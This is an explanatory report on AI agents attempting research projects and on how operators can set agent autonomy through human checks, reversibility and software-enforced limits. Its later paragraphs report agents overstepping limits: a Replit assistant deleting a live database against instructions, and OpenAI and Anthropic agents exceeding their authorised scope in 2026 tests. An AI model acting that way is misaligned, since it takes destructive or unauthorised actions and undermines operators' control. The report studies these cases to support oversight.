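Researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model's tabular input no longer resembles the expected data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers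 would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The researchers still recommended rejecting both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly justified and said the conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

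Many of the problems began with early decisions. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and built the rest of the project on the ideas that remained. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

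The agents submitted drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review process did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. Its comments included many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the plan. These reviews may not be a dependable test of quality, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

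A separate run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence covers only two research questions, and that the graders had their own preferred answers and knew an AI had written the papers. The flaws were severe enough that a blind reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too, but two cases can't show how often agents fail at research.

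METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### How much autonomy to allow

An operator can apply the earlier rule for referring uncertain cases to each kind of action an agent takes. Allowing for the errors that a checker misses, a check is worth its cost if

chance of error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

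Suppose an airline's AI agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and having a person check an action costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $111. If a wrong seat assignment costs $10 to fix, a check saves an average of 18 cents, which is less than the $2 it costs, so the agent should act alone. If wrongly cancelling a ticket costs $600, a check saves an average of $10.80, so a person should approve every cancellation.

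Errors do less harm when they can be reversed. A booking that the airline can restore for a day is safer to delegate than a payment that can't be recovered. Someone has to notice the error in time to undo it, so an action that is reversible in theory may need an alert or a waiting period to be reversible in practice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends testing agents for recoverability whenever they act on external systems or keep a memory.

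Some tasks also take much more effort to check than others. Comparing a refund with the original payment takes seconds, and ordinary software can do it, but experts needed days to grade the research papers. When checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, the operator gains little from an agent that needs a check every time. The person checking must also be willing to disagree with the agent, and earlier experiments showed that people often accept wrong advice.

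Because errors compound, checking work partway through a long task can reduce the number of steps that must be redone. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, and a checker catches every failure and sends the work back. If the only check comes at the end, the agent needs an average of 2.8 attempts, or 56 steps. With a check after every five steps, it redoes only the part that failed and needs about 26 steps. The average number of checks rises from about three to five, but each covers less work. Early checks are especially useful when later work depends on one choice, as it did in the research projects.

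A calculation based on average harm is unsafe when an error could be catastrophic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so a short trial may include none of the catastrophic ones. If an agent has completed 300 tasks without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. When an action could cause catastrophic harm, the operator should decide the worst outcome it could accept and block any action that could lead to a worse one.

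An instruction in the prompt is a weak way to block an action. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests in 2026, their agents went beyond their authorised scope and affected outside organisations. OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

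Limits that the surrounding software enforces, such as read-only access or a spending cap, don't depend on the model following an instruction. They still need testing, because a permission that is too broad can let an agent do damage.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can discard its bad suggestions, but it would be unacceptable working alone. How reliable an agent must be to work alone still depends on the task. The same agent could sort photographs unsupervised, because a misfiled photo is easy to move, but an agent with 99.9% accuracy might still need approval before it cancels someone's medical insurance.
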